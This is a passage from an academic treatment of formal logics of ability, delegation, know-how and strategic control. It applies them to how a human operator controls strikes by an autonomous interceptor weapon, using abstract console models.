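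Forcing can also be defined in this logic. Let □<sub>s</sub>φ mean that φ is true however the system sets its variables. Then ◊<sub>o</sub>□<sub>s</sub>φ means that the operator has one setting that secures φ against every choice by the system, which is equivalent to [o]φ. Reversing the order gives □<sub>s</sub>◊<sub>o</sub>φ, which means that for each choice by the system, the operator has a setting that makes φ true, though she may need a different setting for each choice. At the rewired console, where a strike needs matching signals, □<sub>s</sub>◊<sub>o</sub>φ holds whether φ stands for a strike or for its absence, but ◊<sub>o</sub>□<sub>s</sub>φ holds in neither case. The operator can therefore decide whether a strike occurs if she sees the system's signal before she acts, but she can't guarantee either result without seeing it.

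### Four kinds of power over a strike

The original console separates four powers that the word "control" might refer to.

| The operator's power | Formula | When the system fires | When the system holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a strike | [o]*p* | No | No |
| A veto over a strike | [o]¬*p* ∧ ¬[o]*p* | Yes | Yes |
| Being able to bring a strike about, given what the system does | ◊<sub>o</sub>*p* | Yes | No |
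| Two-way control, given what the system does | ◊<sub>o</sub>*p* ∧ ◊<sub>o</sub>¬*p* | Yes | No |

The last two rows agree only because she can always abort. If the console is locked and the system is firing, ◊<sub>o</sub>*p* is trivially true, since the strike goes ahead when she does nothing. But she has no two-way control, because she cannot make *p* false.

There is also a stronger two-way control, [o]*p* ∧ [o]¬*p*, which does not depend on what the system does and which the operator lacks.

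The weaker kind of two-way control is an awkward thing to require of a weapon, because whether the operator has it changes with the machine's behaviour from one moment to the next. An inspector can't certify it in advance. But she can certify a conditional version:

*f* → controls(o, *p*)

In words, whenever the system fires, it is up to the operator whether there is a strike. This is true in all four worlds of the console, and it seems close to what many people mean when they ask for a human decision behind every attack.

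### Handing over the button

van der Hoek and colleagues model delegation as a change of ownership. The transfer o ⇝<sub>c</sub> s, "the operator gives *c* to the system", is possible only if the operator owns *c*. Afterwards the system owns it, and the values of all the variables are the same as before. One can combine transfers into longer programs with sequences, choices, repetitions and tests, such as "if *c* is true, give it to the system". The formula ⟨τ⟩φ means that the program τ can run and finish with φ true.

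At the console, this formula is true in all four worlds:

⟨o ⇝<sub>c</sub> s⟩ (controls(s, *p*) ∧ ¬controls(o, *p*))

After the transfer, the system owns both *c* and *f*. It can force either a strike or the absence of one, so it has the two-way control that nobody had before. The operator owns nothing, so she has lost both her veto and the control she had whenever the system fired. Aborting just before the handover would not help, because the system could then change *c* from false to true.

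Before the transfer, the operator also had power over which agents control what. Van der Hoek and colleagues call this *second-order control* and write it in capitals. CONTROLS(i, φ) is true if agent i can make φ true, and can also make φ false, by giving away some, all or none of her variables and then setting the ones she has left. At that point, CONTROLS(o, controls(s, *c*)) is true because the operator can give *c* to the system or keep it. The lower-case version, controls(o, controls(s, *c*)), is false because pressing *continue* or *abort* never changes who controls *c*.

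The transfer also ends her second-order control, which is her control over who controls the button. Only the owner of a variable can give it away, so she gets *c* back only if the system returns it.

Human delegation is often more restricted. Van der Hoek and colleagues observe that we may let someone choose on our behalf without letting them pass the choice on to a third person. They sketch a variant in which a fixed list determines who may reassign each variable, regardless of who currently owns it. If the operator is on the list for *c* and the system is not, she can lend *c* to the system and later reclaim it, but the system cannot give it to anyone else. This is probably closer to what a commander means by delegating. However, the operator still has no veto while the system holds *c*, and being able to reclaim *c* is of little use once the system has fired.

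A transfer also doesn't specify how the new owner should use the variable. Wood's commander, who fixes a weapon's area of operation beforehand, gives up less control than the operator does here. We can represent him by adding a variable *a*, for "the weapon may strike in this area", and making a strike require *a*, *c* and *f*. If he owns both *a* and *c*, he can give *c* to the system and still prevent every strike by setting *a* to false.

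Van der Hoek and colleagues contrast their logic with an earlier logic of delegation by Norman and Reed, which is built on stit. In Norman and Reed's logic, someone who sees to it that another agent sees to a result also sees to the result herself, so she can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. But as the independence axiom showed, when two agents choose simultaneously, the only results one can make the other guarantee are those already settled. Transferring a variable avoids this difficulty because the operator gives the system an option it previously lacked, rather than making it do something.

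### A second operator

Suppose a strike also needs the consent of a second human. The operators o₁ and o₂ own *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the system still owns *f*. A strike occurs in only one of the eight possible combinations, the one where all three variables are true.

| Coalition | Can force a strike? | Can prevent one? | Controls whether there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ alone | No | Yes | When o₂ consents and the system fires |
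| The system alone | No | Yes | When both operators consent |
| Both operators | No | Yes | When the system fires |
| o₁ and the system | No | Yes | When o₂ consents |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Always |

The results for o₂ are the same as for o₁. Every agent and every pair has a veto, but only all three agents together can force a strike. This does not establish whether coalition members who cannot communicate would manage to coordinate.

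The second operator adds a safeguard but leaves the first with less control. o₁ controlled whether there was a strike in two of the four combinations at the original console, and now does so in two of eight. The conditional requirement fails for her because the system can fire while o₂ refuses, and then she cannot affect whether there is a strike. The requirement still holds for the operators as a pair, because *f* → controls({o₁, o₂}, *p*) is true in all eight combinations. The console therefore meets a requirement that *humans* control each strike, but not a requirement that some particular human does.

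A second operator also limits the damage from delegation. If o₁ hands *c*₁ to the system, the system still cannot strike without o₂. The system can force a strike alone only if o₂ also hands over her variable.

These results depend on how the design combines the operators' consent. If either operator's consent is enough, so that a strike occurs when the system fires and *c*₁ or *c*₂ is true, neither operator has a veto. Each can force a strike together with the system, and the operators can prevent one only if both refuse. A regulation that required "two humans in the loop" would allow both designs, although only the one that requires both operators' consent gives each a veto.

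### Is a veto enough?

Much of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns strikes that no human has agreed to, and a veto addresses that worry. If [o]¬*p* is true, a strike can happen only if the operator lets it through, and no coalition of other agents can force one. People often count a veto as control in ordinary life. A patient who can refuse an operation but can't compel a surgeon to perform one still has control over whether anyone operates on her.

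There is also a reason not to give the operator more than a veto. Suppose we add a manual button that launches the interceptor regardless of what the system does. She can now force a strike as well as prevent one. By superadditivity and liveness, the system can no longer prevent a strike by holding. If it was holding because it had recognised a school bus, the button has removed a safeguard. Several agents can have a veto over the same outcome, but if one agent has the stronger kind of two-way control over it, no other agent can force or prevent it.

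One objection is that the interceptor can also veto a strike, so if a veto counts as control, the machine has as much control over strikes as the operator does. A defender can accept this, because the requirement was that a human have control, and it was not prompted by concern about machines that can withhold fire.

The objection that a veto only lets its holder refuse what others propose is harder to answer. Suppose the system can fire at target A or target B. The operator can prevent it from hitting A, but only by preventing it from hitting B as well. If the system has chosen A, she cannot redirect it to B, even if she sees the choice in time and knows that B is the lawful target. The person in Article 36's example who fires whenever a light comes on might also have a veto over every shot, if she is free not to fire. But her problem is partly ignorance, whereas the operator may be fully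 informed.

A veto over strikes also gives no protection against a failure to strike. Interceptors usually exist to stop something, such as an incoming rocket, and then "no strike" is the outcome that kills people. The system can bring about that outcome alone by holding, and an operator with only a veto cannot prevent it. A veto seems enough to keep the decision to kill with a human when doing nothing is always tolerable, as with a weapon circling over a town. But when a rocket is on the way, an interceptor's operator also needs the manual button, even though it overrides the system's refusals.

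## Knowing how to bring an outcome about

An agent can have any of the powers described so far without knowing it. The operator can hold a veto without knowing which button exercises it. Kenny's card example showed why an account might also require this knowledge. Several logicians have tried to formalize that requirement, but they disagree about which formula to use.

### A console with a hidden mode

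Suppose the console has two unlabelled buttons, left and right, and the operator must press exactly one. A technician has already set the console to one of two modes. In mode 1, left aborts and right continues, and mode 2 reverses this. The operator has read the manual and knows all this, but nothing on the console shows her which mode it is in. Everything else is as before.

A stit model of this case has two moments, one for each mode, with four histories through each. The operator can tell which button she is pressing, but she can't tell pressing left in mode 1 from pressing left in mode 2, and she can't see what the system is doing. There are now three things to say about her ability to prevent a strike:

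- **She can abort:** ◊[o stit]¬*p*. Some button guarantees that there is no strike. This is true in both modes.
- **She knows that she can:** K<sub>o</sub>◊[o stit]¬*p*. This is also true, because she can abort in each of the modes she cannot rule out.
- **She knows how:** ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p*. There is a button such that, in pressing it, she would know that she was guaranteeing the absence of a strike. This is false. If the console is in mode 1, left does abort, but for all she knows it is in mode 2, where left allows a strike. Right fails in the same way.

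The last two formulas differ only in the order of K<sub>o</sub> and ◊. Each mode has a button that works, but no single button works in all of them.

A light that shows the mode gives her know-how. When it shows mode 1, she can rule out mode 2, so she knows that pressing left prevents a strike. Rewiring the console so that left aborts in both modes also gives her know-how, although she still doesn't know the mode.

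| | Mode hidden | Mode light added | Left aborts in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◊[o stit]¬*p* | True | True | True |
| K<sub>o</sub>◊[o stit]¬*p* | True | True | True |
| ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p* | False | True | True |

One could argue that the operator at the hidden-mode console has no ability here. Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, sees little difference between lacking an ability and having one that you don't know how to use. That seems right for someone who has to rely on the operator with the console as it is. The difference matters to an engineer, because this operator needs only a light that shows the console's mode, while one who lacked causal ability would need a working abort circuit.

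### Action types

Know-how requires the same choice to work in all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Basic stit logic cannot express "the same choice" across these situations, because each choice cell belongs to a single moment. Pressing left in mode 1 and pressing left in mode 2 are therefore different cells, with no history in common.

John Horty and Eric Pacuit concluded in 2017 that stit logic needs *action types*. A type is a kind of action, such as pressing left, and the cells are its *tokens*, or particular performances of it. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, set out their argument to answer it. One person lays a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and another bets on which. In the first version the bettor sees the coin, and in the second she doesn't. She knows how to win only if she sees it, so a formula for know-how should be true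 in the first version and false in the second. K◊[stit]*win*, "she knows that she can win", is true in both, and in Horty and Pacuit's models ◊K[stit]*win* is false in both.

The surprising second result comes from how they model ignorance. They assume that an agent knows nothing about the present moment except what is already settled (K<sub>i</sub>φ → K<sub>i</sub>□φ). Which way she bets is not settled until she bets. She therefore can't distinguish the histories on which she bets heads from those on which she bets tails, so she never knows that she is making the winning bet. On the same assumption, the operator would not satisfy ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p* even with the mode light on.

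Horty and Pacuit attach a type to every choice cell and define a new operator:

- [i kstit]φ is true at m/h when, at every moment *i* cannot tell apart from m, φ is true on all the histories on which she performs the same type of action as she performs on m/h.

The formula for know-how is then ◊[i kstit]φ. Without the light, *pressing left* allows a strike in mode 2 and *pressing right* allows one in mode 1, so ◊[o kstit]¬*p* is false. With the light, only one mode is left to consider, so the formula is true. The definition also assumes that the same types of action are available at any two moments the agent cannot tell apart.

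Duijf and colleagues object to the assumption about settled knowledge because it implies that agents never know anything about what they are doing. They prove that, without it, the original formula is adequate. They take any of Horty and Pacuit's models and change only the relation that represents ignorance, so that an agent fails to distinguish two moment-history pairs only if she failed to before *and* she performs the same type of action on both. They then delete the types. For every φ that does not itself mention knowledge, [i kstit]φ is true in the old model exactly when K<sub>i</sub>[i stit]φ is true in the new one. So ◊K<sub>i</sub>[i stit]φ attributes know-how in the same cases as ◊[i kstit]φ.

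The hidden-mode model above already works this way, because it lets the operator know which button she is pressing. Whether this approach really avoids types is debatable. A modeller must still decide that the operator can't distinguish pressing left in one mode from pressing left in the other, and the label mostly served to specify this. But the theorem does show that the language needs no extra logical operator for these cases. Khaitovich, who compared the two formulas in 2022, still described the question as open.

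### Where the simple formula may fail

The models that Duijf and colleagues construct satisfy two conditions, and real consoles can violate both.

Under the *own-action condition*, K<sub>i</sub>φ → K<sub>i</sub>[i stit]φ, an agent knows nothing about the present beyond what her own action guarantees. An operator would violate this condition if she had studied the interceptor's software well enough to predict that it would not fire at a hospital, even though it could. Duijf and colleagues make the same point about game theory, where players usually know that their opponents will avoid ridiculous moves.

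The other condition, ◊K<sub>i</sub>φ → K<sub>i</sub>◊φ, means that if an agent could come to know φ by acting, she already knows that φ is possible. They show that this is equivalent to ◊K<sub>i</sub>[i stit]φ → K<sub>i</sub>◊[i stit]φ, so anyone who knows how to do something also knows that she can.

This might fail if the operator cannot tell whether the system has locked the console. Suppose the console is open, and aborting is an action that exists only at an open console. If she aborted, she would know that the console was open and that she was preventing a strike, so ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p* is true. But if she continues, she does not know that she could have prevented a strike, because for all she knows the console was locked. She then apparently knows how to prevent a strike without knowing that she can.

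The puzzle disappears if we describe her action as *pressing the abort button*, which she can also do at a locked console. Pressing it fails in some of the situations she cannot rule out, so she lacks know-how. This seems the better description for weapons, since the operator has to decide whether to press. Duijf and colleagues leave open whether their formula is adequate when an agent may not know which actions are available to her.

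### Know-how as an operator of its own

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, approach the problem from coalition logic. Their example is a traveller at a fork who knows that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. They use *epistemic transition systems*, which consist of states, a relation for each agent that links the states she can't tell apart, and rules that take the system from one state to the next according to how the agents "vote". K<sub>C</sub> is the usual knowledge operator applied to a coalition C, and S<sub>C</sub>φ is Pauly's [C]φ under another name. Know-how gets a new operator:

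- H<sub>C</sub>φ is true when C has a *single* joint vote that guarantees φ from every state that C cannot distinguish from the present one.

At the hidden-mode console, S<sub>o</sub>¬*p* and K<sub>o</sub>S<sub>o</sub>¬*p* are true and H<sub>o</sub>¬*p* is false. There is no need to add action types, because the same set of votes is assumed to be available in every state. That assumption is questionable when a console is locked.

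Naumov and Tao give a complete set of axioms for the three operators. Know-how implies ability (H<sub>C</sub>φ → S<sub>C</sub>φ), and it also implies knowledge of the ability. Two more principles make know-how transparent to those who have it or lack it:

H<sub>C</sub>φ → K<sub>C</sub>H<sub>C</sub>φ and ¬H<sub>C</sub>φ → K<sub>C</sub>¬H<sub>C</sub>φ

The principle that an operator who lacks know-how knows that she lacks it is hard to believe of real operators. Someone who trained on a console where the left button always aborted may be sure that she knows how to stop a strike, yet in mode 2 she will press the wrong button. The logic excludes this case because it represents ignorance only as an inability to tell situations apart, which leaves no room for mistaken beliefs. A certificate based on the operator's own report of her know-how would therefore be less reliable than these axioms suggest.

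Another approach gives knowing how its own logical operator instead of defining it through knowledge-that. According to *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023), critics had complained that simply combining standard operators for knowledge and ability does not give a natural notion of knowing how. Yanjing Wang instead introduced a two-place operator for knowing how to achieve one thing *given* another, which requires a single plan that works from every state in which the given condition holds. The console operator knows how to prevent a strike given mode 1, and how to prevent one given mode 2, but not how to prevent one given that the mode is 1 or 2. A manual can teach roughly this kind of conditional know-how, but she would still have to guess which plan to use at the console.

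The stit and coalition approaches are closely related. In *Ability and knowledge*, Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025) translate both the structures and the formulas of epistemic transition systems into a stit logic with action types. They also prove that their extended stit language can express more. The translation does not settle whether action types are needed, because the stit logic it uses already includes them.

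### Before, during and after the choice

An operator's knowledge changes as she acts, so anyone judging her conduct has to specify which stage they mean. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) takes three stages of knowledge from game theory and treats know-how separately. *Ex ante* knowledge is what an agent knows regardless of which action she chooses. *Ex interim* knowledge is what she knows once she has chosen but before she learns what others are choosing at the same time. *Ex post* knowledge is what she knows after everyone's choices have been revealed and taken effect.

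At the hidden-mode console, the operator knows ex ante that exactly one button aborts. If she presses left, she knows ex interim that she is pressing left, but not whether she is aborting. If the system fired and there was a strike, she can work out ex post that the console was in mode 2. If the system fired and there was no strike, she can work out that the console was in mode 1 and that she prevented the strike. If the system held, there would have been no strike in either mode, so she cannot tell even from a complete record of both agents' choices whether her own choice guaranteed that outcome.

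In the formalism of Duijf and colleagues, K<sub>o</sub>φ expresses ex interim knowledge, and K<sub>o</sub>□φ roughly expresses ex ante knowledge. Know-how in the sense of ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]φ is thus the possibility of agent o having ex interim knowledge that o sees to it that φ. The agent need not have this knowledge before choosing, but gaining it only afterwards is not enough.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a story adapted from a *Mission: Impossible* film to show why the stages matter for blame. Luther and Benji must each cut a wire on one of two linked bombs. The correct colours depend on which detonators Ethan has retrieved, and they have lost contact with him. Ethan has retrieved only the detonator for Benji's bomb, so Luther ought to cut green. In one version, Luther doesn't know this, cuts red because red is statistically the better bet, and sets off his bomb. In the other,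 Luther has found out what Ethan did, is secretly working for the terrorists, and cuts red to set off the bomb.

In both versions Luther behaves the same way outwardly and sees to it that his bomb explodes. Only the treacherous Luther does so knowingly, and the innocent Luther could not have knowingly set off a bomb whatever he chose. An inquiry that judged the innocent Luther by what everyone knew after the explosion would confuse ex post knowledge with ex interim knowledge. The same mistake is easy to make about an operator who pressed left in mode 2.

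### What a group knows and what its members can do

Suppose the technician can see the mode light but has no buttons, and the operator has the buttons but can't see the light. Neither alone knows how to prevent a strike, but in Naumov and Tao's logic the two together do.

This is because the logic uses *distributed* knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled all their information. A coalition can distinguish two states if any of its members can. The technician *t* can tell mode 1 from mode 2, so the pair can too, and H<sub>{o, t}</sub>¬*p* is true. Naumov and Tao defend this reading for groups such as a panel of experts who meet to devise a strategy. They note that other situations need *common* knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

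If the technician is in another building and the telephone is out, the pair still has distributed know-how, but the operator has to guess. A military organisation could therefore satisfy a requirement of "human know-how" in this sense without the information ever reaching the person who can press the button. A more useful requirement would be that the operator herself has know-how *after* whatever communication the design makes available in time. The specification would then have to cover the reliability of the telephone.

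Even people who pool their information and know everything about the situation may fail because they cannot predict each other's choices. In one of Hawke's examples, two generals will defeat an enemy if they attack at the same time, but they can't communicate and have not agreed on a time. They might win by luck, but they cannot guarantee it. In coalition logic they still count as able to guarantee victory, because some combination of their actions guarantees it. Hawke concludes that coalition logic tacitly assumes reliable communication within a coalition.

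He adds an operator for what a pair can guarantee *without* communicating. They can guarantee φ in this sense when some combination of their actions guarantees φ and one of them has an action that secures φ as long as neither takes an action that by itself rules φ out.

We can test this with two operators in separate rooms. Hawke's definition covers only two-player games, so we assume the software is set to fire and only the operators have a choice.

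- If the abort requires both of them to press *abort*, they can prevent the strike without communicating. Pressing *continue* would make the strike certain, so each can count on the other not to do it.
- If each has a left and a right button, and the abort works only when they press *matching* buttons, they cannot. Neither button rules out success, and neither operator can tell which one the other will press.

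Without communication, agents who can achieve an outcome cannot always achieve what follows from it. At the matching console, the operators can guarantee the outcome *we abort by both pressing left*, because pressing right would defeat that goal and each can rely on the other to avoid it. But they cannot guarantee the less demanding outcome *we abort*, because given only the order "abort", neither knows whether the other will press left or right. Coalition logic cannot represent this difference, because its monotonicity principle implies that a group able to achieve an outcome can also achieve every weaker one.

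Hawke's result depends on generous assumptions about the pair. It must be common knowledge between them that they share the goal, that each will take an action that guarantees it if there is one, and that neither will sabotage it. They must also know the structure of the game and its present state. These assumptions are reasonable for two generals who both want to win, but less so for two operators at a weapon, since one reason for requiring a second operator is that the two may disagree about whether to strike. On the other hand, Hawke deliberately leaves out the psychological cues that help real people coordinate, which might well lead two operators from the same training course to both press left.

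### A hidden target

Now suppose the operator has her original *continue* and *abort* buttons, which always work, but can't tell whether the target is hostile or civilian. To set aside the system's choice, suppose also that she knows the software will fire at any target, so there is a strike exactly when she continues. Let *h* stand for "the target is hostile".

She knows how to guarantee that no civilian is struck, by aborting, and how to guarantee that a hostile target is struck, by continuing. She does not know how to guarantee *both*, so that a strike occurs if and only if the target is hostile (*p* ↔ *h*). To do that, she would have to *continue* if the target is hostile and *abort* if it is civilian. She has the causal ability and knows that she has it, but, as with the hidden mode, she does not know which action is needed.

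| Outcome | Software fires at anything | Software fires only and always at hostile targets |
|---|---|---|
| No civilian is struck (*p* → *h*) | She knows how: abort | She knows how: either button |
| Any hostile target is struck (*h* → *p*) | She knows how: continue | She knows how: continue |
| Both (*p* ↔ *h*) | She does not know how | She knows how: continue |

Whether an operator knows how to control a weapon therefore depends on the outcome in question. A humanitarian lawyer who cares about civilian deaths and a commander who wants the weapon to hit the right targets can reach opposite verdicts about the same operator, with the same controls and the same gaps in her knowledge. Both are correct about the outcome they have in mind. The lawyer's outcome is also suspiciously easy to achieve, since an operator can do so by aborting every time, and no army will buy a weapon to use it that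 way.

The last column is a problem because an operator can know how to bring about the outcome without knowing what she is striking. Suppose that the software never misclassifies a target and that the operator knows this. She can then guarantee the discriminating outcome by pressing *continue* every time, without learning whether a particular target is a tank or a school bus. She has full know-how with respect to *p* ↔ *h*, yet she is hardly better informed than the person in Article 36's example who presses a button whenever a light comes on. If a policy requires her to know what she is striking, it has to include that requirement separately, as K<sub>o</sub>*h* ∨ K<sub>o</sub>¬*h*.

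K<sub>o</sub> allows no exceptions and no real classifier is perfect, so an operator who relies on one does not *know* that a strike will hit only hostile targets. Being 99% sure is given no weight here, and giving it some would require degrees of belief.

### Knowing everything that follows

Epistemic logic also greatly overstates what people know. In Naumov and Tao's system, as in most others, an agent knows everything provable, and if she knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, she knows ψ. So she knows every logical consequence of what she knows, however long it would take to work out. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*.

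The formula ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p* can attribute know-how to an operator who has none. Suppose the mode light is replaced with a display of a twenty-digit number, and the manual says that the console is in mode 1 if the number is prime and in mode 2 if it isn't. The operator sees the number, so in every situation she cannot rule out, the display shows that number and the console is in the same mode. The formula is therefore true, just as it was with the light. But she has perhaps ten seconds and no calculator, so she can't work out which mode the console is in.

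One reply, in the spirit of Jaakko Hintikka, who founded modern epistemic logic in the 1960s, is to read K<sub>o</sub> as what follows from the operator's information. This makes the axioms true, but K<sub>o</sub> no longer describes what she has concluded. Hintikka later proposed admitting *impossible worlds*, such as one where a prime number is not prime. If she cannot rule such worlds out, she no longer counts as knowing the mode. It is hard to say, though, which impossibilities a given person can rule out. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern suggested in 1988 that *explicit* knowledge of φ should require both K<sub>i</sub>φ and *awareness* of φ, where the modeller lists what each agent is aware of. Other logicians let an agent know only what she can compute with some procedure available to her, which can include a time limit.

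A time limit seems the most useful of these for a weapon, because an engineer can measure how long trained operators take to read the display and press the right button. The awareness approach needs similar evidence, since otherwise the modeller simply decides what to put on the list.

However, assuming omniscience can only overstate what the operator knows how to do. If ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p* is false, then even a perfect reasoner with the operator's information could not pick out the right button, so neither can the operator. The negative verdict on the hidden-mode console therefore still stands. The objection does undermine positive verdicts, such as a manufacturer's claim that the operator knew how to stop a strike because all the necessary information was on her screen.

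## Keeping control over time

An interceptor may raise dozens of alerts in a night, and what the operator can do about each one depends on what she and the system did before. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which amounts to coalition logic with time added, to describe such interactions. ATL can express that the operator has a way to prevent strikes all night, and also that she can shut the weapon down at any point during the night. A weapon can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

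### Strategies and paths

ATL describes a system with a *concurrent game model*, which specifies the system's possible states, the actions available to each agent in each state, and the state that follows each combination of actions. A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can lead to the next. A *strategy* specifies an agent's action in each situation, and a coalition's strategy consists of one strategy for each member.

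The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true in a state when coalition C has a strategy that makes γ true on every path from that state, whatever everyone else does. The condition γ uses one of four temporal operators:

- Xφ: φ is true in the next state.
- Gφ: φ is true now and always from now on.
- Fφ: φ is true now or at some later time.
- φ U ψ: ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true until then.

Coalition logic's [C]φ is therefore equivalent to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ. The coalition in ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ has no members, so no one follows a strategy and φ must be true at every point on every path.

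Agents with little power over the next step may still have power in the long run. Jamroga puts the carriage and its two robots on a track with three positions. Neither robot alone can ever guarantee that the carriage reaches a particular position. But robot 1 can keep it away from position 1 forever, by waiting whenever the carriage is at position 0 and pushing whenever it is at position 2.

### A safe strategy and a working abort button

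There are two requirements that a policy might express as "the operator can prevent a strike":

- ⟨⟨o⟩⟩G¬*strike*: the operator has a strategy under which no strike ever occurs.
- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨o⟩⟩X *aborted*: whatever anyone does, she can always abort at the next step.

Consider an interceptor with an arming key, where *aborted* is true only when the weapon is shut down.

| State | What the operator can do | What comes next |
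|---|---|---|
| Standby | Wait, arm or shut down | Standby, armed or shut down, as she chose |
| Armed | Nothing | A strike if the system fires, otherwise still armed |
| Strike | Nothing | No further change |
| Shut down | Nothing | No further change |

In standby, the first requirement holds because the operator never has to turn the key. The second fails because she can't abort after turning it.

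The first requirement is very weak, because an operator meets it if she can decline to switch the weapon on, however it behaves afterwards. It also assumes that she follows her strategy perfectly from the start. If she turns the key by mistake, she no longer has a strategy for preventing a strike. Under the second requirement, she can still prevent the strike after a mistake, until the moment it occurs. The second requirement implies the first as long as no strike has occurred yet and none can occur in an aborted state, because she could abort at every step. A legal duty to provide a stop button most naturally means something like the second requirement.

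The second requirement depends on how long a step lasts, which the modeller decides. If a step lasts one second and pressing the button takes two, no operator can abort "at the next step", even if the button works perfectly.

### Beating a deadline

Suppose each step lasts one second. An alert opens a window, and the system fires when the window closes unless the operator has answered by then. She needs 4 seconds to read the alert, 5 to classify the target and 2 to press *continue* or *abort*. The console accepts no answer until she has classified the target. Each state records how much of this work remains and how much time is left, and the question is whether this formula is true:

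⟨⟨o⟩⟩(¬*closed* U *answered*)

It is true exactly when the remaining work fits into the remaining time. The whole task takes 11 seconds, so she has no strategy if the window is 10 seconds, because it closes while she is still pressing the button. With a 12-second window, she has a strategy and can hesitate for up to one second.

If two alerts arrive together, each with a 12-second window, the operator has a strategy for answering either one but none for answering both, because that takes 22 seconds. The system fires by default on the alert she leaves unanswered, and no human has approved that strike. If the default were to hold fire, an incoming rocket might get through.

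Spacing the alerts out helps, but gaps of exactly 10 seconds are too short for her to keep up. She answers the first alert with one second to spare, the second just in time and the third one second late. For an endless stream of alerts, the spacing has to average at least 11 seconds.

A strategy has to work no matter what anyone else does, including whoever causes the alerts. So if an enemy can launch two rockets at once, the operator has no strategy, even if the enemy has never done so. Adding a second operator would restore the strategy, provided the two have agreed who takes which alert. Reasoning about how likely two alerts are to coincide requires a probabilistic logic.

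### What a strategy may depend on

If the console accepted answers before classification, the operator could abort within two seconds and keep her veto in a 10-second window. She still could not guarantee that a strike occurs if and only if the target is hostile, because she would have to start pressing by second 8 and would not finish classifying until second 9.

ATL as defined so far gets this case wrong because, as Jamroga points out, it assumes that every agent always knows the current state. "Press *abort* if the target is civilian" therefore counts as a strategy for her even before she has read the alert.

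The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. At second 8, a civilian target and a hostile one look the same to her, so a uniform strategy has to treat them alike. No uniform strategy can distinguish between them within the 10-second window, but one can within the 12-second window.

An operator can have a uniform strategy that works without knowing which one it is. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *objective* ability, which requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state, from *subjective* ability, which requires one that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. At the console with the hidden mode, the operator has the objective ability to prevent a strike, because one of the two buttons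 works and always pressing it is a uniform strategy. She lacks the subjective ability, which for a single choice is the know-how described earlier.

Strategies also differ in how much they let an agent remember. A *memoryless* strategy depends only on the present state, or on what the agent can observe of it, while a strategy with *perfect recall* can depend on the whole history. Jamroga proves that when agents have perfect information, this difference does not affect whether any ATL formula is true. It does matter in ATL∗, a richer language in which a single strategy may have to meet several temporal goals. In his example, a robot has to both clean and deliver, so it needs to remember which it has already done.

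Under imperfect information, memory matters even for simple goals. Suppose the mode light flashes once when the operator sits down. She knows which button aborts if she remembers the flash; otherwise the two modes look the same to her and she has to guess. Real operators remember some of a shift and forget the rest, so neither perfect-recall nor memoryless strategies describe them very well.

### Changing one's mind

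Strategies in standard ATL are *revocable*, meaning that an agent can drop one and adopt another. Suppose the operator has both an abort button and the manual launch button, and consider this formula:

⟨⟨o⟩⟩G(¬*strike* ∧ ⟨⟨o⟩⟩X *strike*)

In words, she can prevent strikes forever while always remaining able to order one. The formula is true in standard ATL because the inner ⟨⟨o⟩⟩ lets her abandon the strategy that the outer one introduced. In 2007 Thomas Ågotnes, Valentin Goranko and Jamroga studied *irrevocable* strategies, to which an agent stays committed. Under such strategies the formula is false, because a strategy that never produces a strike cannot also produce one at the next step.

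The revocable reading suits an operator at a console, who can change her mind as long as her buttons work. The irrevocable reading is closer to the case of a commander who programs a weapon and releases it, since the weapon will carry out his plan whatever he learns later. ATL can also represent this commander without irrevocable strategies, by giving him no further actions after the release. The abort requirement means the same on both readings, because its outer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ commits no agent to a strategy.

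### Strategies a person can follow

In ATL, a strategy can be an arbitrary table with a separate entry for each of a million states. No operator could learn such a table, but by ATL's definition she would still be able to bring about the outcome. Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano therefore proposed counting only *natural strategies*, which are short enough for a person to follow.

A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent applies the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule has a condition that is always true (⊤), so she always has something to do. For example:

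1. If *civilian*, abort.
2. If *unclear* ∧ *near a town*, abort.
3. If ⊤, continue.

The complexity of a strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. Here it is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, counting each named condition as one symbol. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) writes ⟨⟨C⟩⟩<sup>≤k</sup>γ to mean that C has a natural strategy of complexity at most k that guarantees γ. For strategies with memory, the conditions are regular expressions, which are patterns that a history can match, such as "an alert, then any number of quiet seconds, then another alert". The complexity is then their total length.

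*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) applies the idea to elections, where a voter should be able to check that the authorities registered and counted her vote correctly. A check that only a cryptographer could carry out would be little use to her. In this version, a strategy's conditions use only propositions assigned to the agent. If she can observe these, her strategy is automatically uniform, because states that look the same to her trigger the same rule.

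The symbol count is a rough measure of difficulty. "The number on the display is prime" can count as a single symbol, even if the operator has no time to check it. For a coalition, the complexity is the sum over its members, although each person follows only her own rules. The bound k also has to be chosen, presumably by testing how many rules trained operators can follow under pressure.

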